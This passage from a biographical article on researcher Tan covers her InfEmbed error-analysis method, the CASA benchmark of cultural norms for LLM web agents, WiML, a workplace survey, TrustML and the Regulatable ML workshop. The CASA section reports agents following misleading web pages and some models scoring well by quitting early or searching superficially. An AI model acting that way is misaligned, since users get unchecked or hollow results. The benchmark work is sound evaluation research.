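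In one test, an image classifier made many mistakes on both vine snakes and analog clocks. The most harmful training images all contained clock hands, which look somewhat like thin snakes. In another test, a model labeled all 45 business stories in one group as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. Another group contained 139 stories about technology companies that the model usually labeled "business". Most had the label "science/technology" in the data set, so some of these errors may have been mistakes in the labels.

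The team also planted a misleading mark in X-ray training images from one age group. InfEmbed found the resulting errors, and about 80% of the training images it identified as harmful carried the mark.

On a benchmark of 1,235 models with known faults, InfEmbed beat the leading method, Domino, in eight of nine categories. On a second benchmark it found 91% of the planted faults, compared with 85% for the best rival, but its false discovery rate was also higher, at 15% compared with 7%. InfEmbed can find only the kinds of error that appear in the test data, and a person still has to work out what the harmful examples have in common.

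### Web agents and social norms

At Salesforce, Tan worked on language model agents that carry out tasks on websites. She and six others wrote *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a benchmark called CASA. It tests whether agents notice when a request or a web page conflicts with a social norm. One request asks for a loudly ticking clock as a gift for a friend in China who has just had a baby, but giving a clock there is associated with death and bad luck.

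CASA has 1,225 requests and 622 artificial web pages, covering shopping and discussion forums in 17 countries. GPT-4o wrote the requests, and three native speakers from each country checked the norms. The team then compared models as ordinary chatbots and as web agents. The table shows how often each one recognized that a request broke a norm:

| Model | Chatbot, shopping | Chatbot, forums | Agent, shopping | Agent, forums |
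|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 40.8% | 9.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 57.1% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 22.0% | 46.9% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.1% | 51.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.2% | 53.4% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

Qiu and colleagues thought that agents did worse because they reduced each request to keywords for the task. When the team told GPT-4 how to handle inappropriate requests and gave it two examples, its recognition rate in shopping rose from 5.4% to 32.2%, but its rate of helpful answers to acceptable requests fell from 91.1% to 71.6%.

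The web pages contained misleading content, such as a shop that offered only unsuitable gifts, to test whether agents would follow it. The four standard GPT models did so in 25% to 46% of shopping cases and 15% to 57% of forum cases. An agent that gave up also counted as avoiding the violation, so a low rate isn't always a good sign. Versions of GPT-3.5 with extra training on cultural information did well in shopping partly because they stopped early or searched for a phrase without checking whether the results met the user's need.

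GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own. The team compared only 40 of its grades, ten for each measure, with human judgments. These matched almost perfectly for recognizing violations but only moderately for helpfulness (a correlation of 0.51). The benchmark is entirely in English and treats norms as national, although people within a country may disagree about them.

These figures describe an early generation of agents. GPT-4o completed only 9.6% of general web tasks in a separate test, so some of the failures on CASA probably reflected poor web skills as well as poor cultural awareness. Newer research also covers groups of agents working together, and *MAStrike* (2026) found that existing safeguards don't necessarily carry over to them.

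## Community organizing and work on regulation

Since at least 2018, Tan has also mentored researchers, organized events and overseen the review of papers. Much of this volunteer work concerns the subjects she studies, and it sometimes involves people who have worked with her or criticized her.

### Women in Machine Learning

WiML began in 2006 as a workshop for the fairly small number of women then working in the field. According to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the founders wanted women to meet, find mentors and exchange ideas. A board of directors oversees the workshops and chooses a committee to organize each one. WiML holds events alongside major research conferences, usually ICML in the summer and NeurIPS in December. These events combine technical talks with posters, career advice and roundtables, where a few people discuss one subject with a mentor.

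Tan was a mentor before she became president. In December 2020 she wrote in *Older News* that it was her third year leading a roundtable on fellowships and grants, so she probably started in 2018, the year Microsoft gave her a dissertation grant. She later led roundtables on causal inference (2021), trustworthy machine learning (December 2023), interpretability (July 2024) and non-traditional paths into machine learning (December 2024).

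Sarah Osentoski was WiML's president from 2019 to 2022. Tan had taken over by July 2023, when she gave the president's remarks at the ICML event. She gave them again in December 2023, in July and December 2024, and in December 2025. At the December 2024 and 2025 workshops, her remarks were scheduled for 15 to 20 minutes at the end of the day.

It is unclear whether Tan is still president. Women in Machine Learning announced a symposium in Seoul for 8 July 2026, but neither that announcement nor ICML's listing names a president.

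### A survey of AI workplaces

WiML also paid for a survey of working conditions in AI, with support from Black in AI, a similar group for Black researchers. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Tan is sixth of the nine authors, who represent five such groups. The paper doesn't specify what each author did.

The survey was open from November 2023 to March 2024. It asked up to 55 questions on topics such as belonging, pay, misconduct and disability. Most questions asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a positive statement about their employer. The team advertised the survey on the groups' mailing lists and at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, where people could play a "spin the wheel" game. To attract people from majority groups, the team also offered ten $100 gift cards and asked senior figures at Apple, Google and Google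 DeepMind to encourage their staff to take part.

Of the 1,260 people who took part, 796 gave complete responses. The reported completion rate is 73%, but those numbers give 63%. About 56% of the 796 worked or studied in academia, and the rest worked in industry. Women made up 61% of the sample, compared with about 22% of the field.

Most respondents were fairly content. The typical answer to every agree-or-disagree item in the main categories was "agree" or "strongly agree", and 66% had never considered leaving their employer over diversity, equity and inclusion issues. But 19% had considered it at least several times a year.

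Disabled respondents reported some of the worst experiences. Of the 92 respondents with a disability or chronic condition, about 46% weren't comfortable discussing their difficulties with their employer. The paper wrongly calls this a majority. About 41% weren't confident that they could ask for adjustments without harming their careers. Sixty of the 92 (65%) had experienced microaggressions (everyday slights against people from marginalized groups), compared with 48% of the whole sample.

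Women and people of other minority genders gave more unfavorable answers than men. They made up 82% of those who reported microaggressions but at most 70% of the sample. Race was harder to analyze because so many respondents were white women. When Abdulsalam and colleagues separated the answers by gender, race seemed to matter mainly among people who weren't men. But to keep each group above 30 people, they had to combine several racial minorities into one category and count East and South Asians with white people as the majority. These results only weakly support the claim in Women in Machine Learning's *New Study Release!* that people in more than one disadvantaged group face "compounded disadvantages".

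The larger problem is that people chose whether to take part. The survey therefore can't show how common microaggressions are among AI workers in general, and even the gaps between groups may be misleading. If women with bad experiences were especially keen to answer, while many men came for the prizes, the gap between women and men would look larger than it is, and a significance test wouldn't reveal the mistake. There is some sign of this in the data, since people who kept their gender, race, sexual orientation or disability status private gave more favorable answers than any group that disclosed it, and the team suspected that prizes had attracted many of them.

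The team had hoped to help job seekers compare employers, but only Google DeepMind, Google and Apple had at least 30 respondents each, and none differed significantly from the other employers. A single survey also can't show whether conditions are improving, and the answers predate the cuts that several large American companies made to their diversity programs in 2025. The team hopes to repeat the survey.

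### The Trustworthy ML Initiative

Tan's other main organization, the Trustworthy ML Initiative (TrustML), grew out of her research area, trustworthy machine learning, which aims to make models explainable, fair, private and reliable under unusual conditions. In October 2020, TrustML announced that it had "launched recently" and would hold its first seminar on 29 October. Tan, then at Facebook, signed the announcement with eight others, including Hima Lakkaraju of Harvard and Sara Hooker of Google Brain. Khipu's *Sara Hooker* describes Hooker as a co-founder of TrustML.

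The founders thought that newcomers faced too many papers with no clear guide to them, and that early-career researchers struggled to get noticed. They set four goals:

- make basic resources easy for newcomers to find;
- give early-career researchers somewhere to present their work;
- encourage discussion and debate about new research;
- build a community of researchers and practitioners.

TrustML collected links to courses and textbooks and planned a seminar every two weeks, with short talks by students. Cynthia Rudin was among the first speakers it announced, in the same year that she and her colleagues published their criticism of Tan's COMPAS audit. The group also introduced an early-career researcher on Twitter every Tuesday.

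The Trustworthy ML Initiative's larger events included a social at NeurIPS in December 2020, with games, a panel and mentoring, and an anniversary meeting with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute on 28 October 2021. In 2022 its *thursday series* changed from seminars to career advice and reading groups, and researchers often joined the discussions of their own papers. A symposium that October covered what large pre-trained models meant for the field and whether companies should pay outsiders to find faults in their models.

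Tan isn't listed as a speaker, moderator or host at the social, the anniversary meeting or the symposium, so any contribution she made to them was probably behind the scenes. It is unclear how active TrustML has been since 2022.

### Debugging models and reviewing papers

In December 2018, while still a student, Tan announced that she was co-organizing a workshop on debugging machine learning models at ICLR 2019, another large conference. Debugging a model means finding out why it makes mistakes and fixing them. The organizers invited demonstrations as well as papers. Tan returned to the subject in 2023 with InfEmbed, the method for grouping a model's errors by their likely cause.

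She has also helped decide which papers appear at FAccT. In 2023, the conference listed her, with Facebook as her affiliation, as one of 24 area chairs for algorithm development, a subject close to her own research. Other area chairs covered law, philosophy or the social sciences. She was appointed again in 2026, so she has held the role at least twice.

### Regulatable ML

Tan's clearest involvement with regulation is Regulatable ML, a NeurIPS workshop about the gap between what laws require and what machine learning can deliver or verify. She co-organized it in 2023, and in 2024 she was on the core team with Lakkaraju, Jiaqi Ma and Chirag Agarwal, with five students also helping. According to the workshop's overview, turning policies into algorithms is difficult, and the principles behind different rules may conflict.

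A ban on discrimination in lending shows why. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 in another. A lender with perfect foresight could approve exactly the people who would repay. Its error rate would be zero in both groups, but its approval rates would be 80% and 60%. To make the approval rates equal, it would have to reject some people who would repay or approve some who wouldn't. A programmer has to choose which kind of equality to build in, and the law may not specify one.

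A regulator then has to check the result, perhaps without seeing the model. "Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees", a 2024 talk, covered work by Masserova, Polychroniadou and Takahashi. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so a company could prove that its decision tree meets a fairness test while keeping the tree secret. Tan's audits also deal with models that companies keep secret, but they don't need the company's cooperation. A proof can give much firmer results, but it covers only the definition of fairness chosen for the test.

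Many privacy rules require organizations to collect only the personal data they need, the subject of a 2024 talk called "The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning". But it isn't obvious when a model needs a piece of information. In the census example from Tan's work with Chang, a regulator who looked only at the average error might conclude that race was unnecessary and miss the harm to a small group.

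Rules on privacy and discrimination can also conflict. European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, yet an auditor often needs that data to check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently. Regulatable ML included a talk on this conflict in 2023, "Necessity of Processing Sensitive Data for Bias Detection and Monitoring". The problem applies directly to Tan's audits, which use race and gender to look for bias.

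Explanations may not settle the matter either, because a company that supplies them has an interest in looking good. The *Regulatable ML* workshop at NeurIPS listed a 2024 poster by Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri called "Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated". InfEmbed relies on similar estimates of each training example's influence. Such estimates could still help engineers who want to find their own mistakes, but a regulator would need a way to check them.

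The workshop's scope has widened since it began. The first keynote speaker in 2023, Rayid Ghani, spoke on how to design systems that governments can regulate. He had run Tan's Data Science for Social Good fellowship nine years earlier. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke on why and how to regulate "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. One poster that year was about verifying international agreements on AI.

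Regulatable ML's 2025 *Call for Papers* went further into AI safety. Its topics included containing AI agents, independent audits and "safety labels", and who should be liable when an agent causes harm. They also included building AI systems that don't act on their own, as a way to avoid losing control of them. The call lists no organizers, so Tan's role in 2025 is unconfirmed, as is her role in any 2026 workshop.

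### Her own statements

The workshop's overviews and calls for papers are joint texts, and organizers often invite speakers they disagree with, so the texts and the choice of speakers are poor evidence of Tan's own views on regulation.

No known talk, interview or post gives her own view of AI regulation or the risks of advanced AI. The dated list on her website, which runs from July 2014 to December 2024, includes talks and lectures on interpretability, bias in data sets and risk scores in healthcare, but none that she describes as about regulation or AI risk. She may have discussed either subject in her WiML remarks or in interviews that the list leaves out. In her research, she comes closest when she argues that deleting race from a model can hide bias, which matters for regulation but isn't a proposal for what the law should require.
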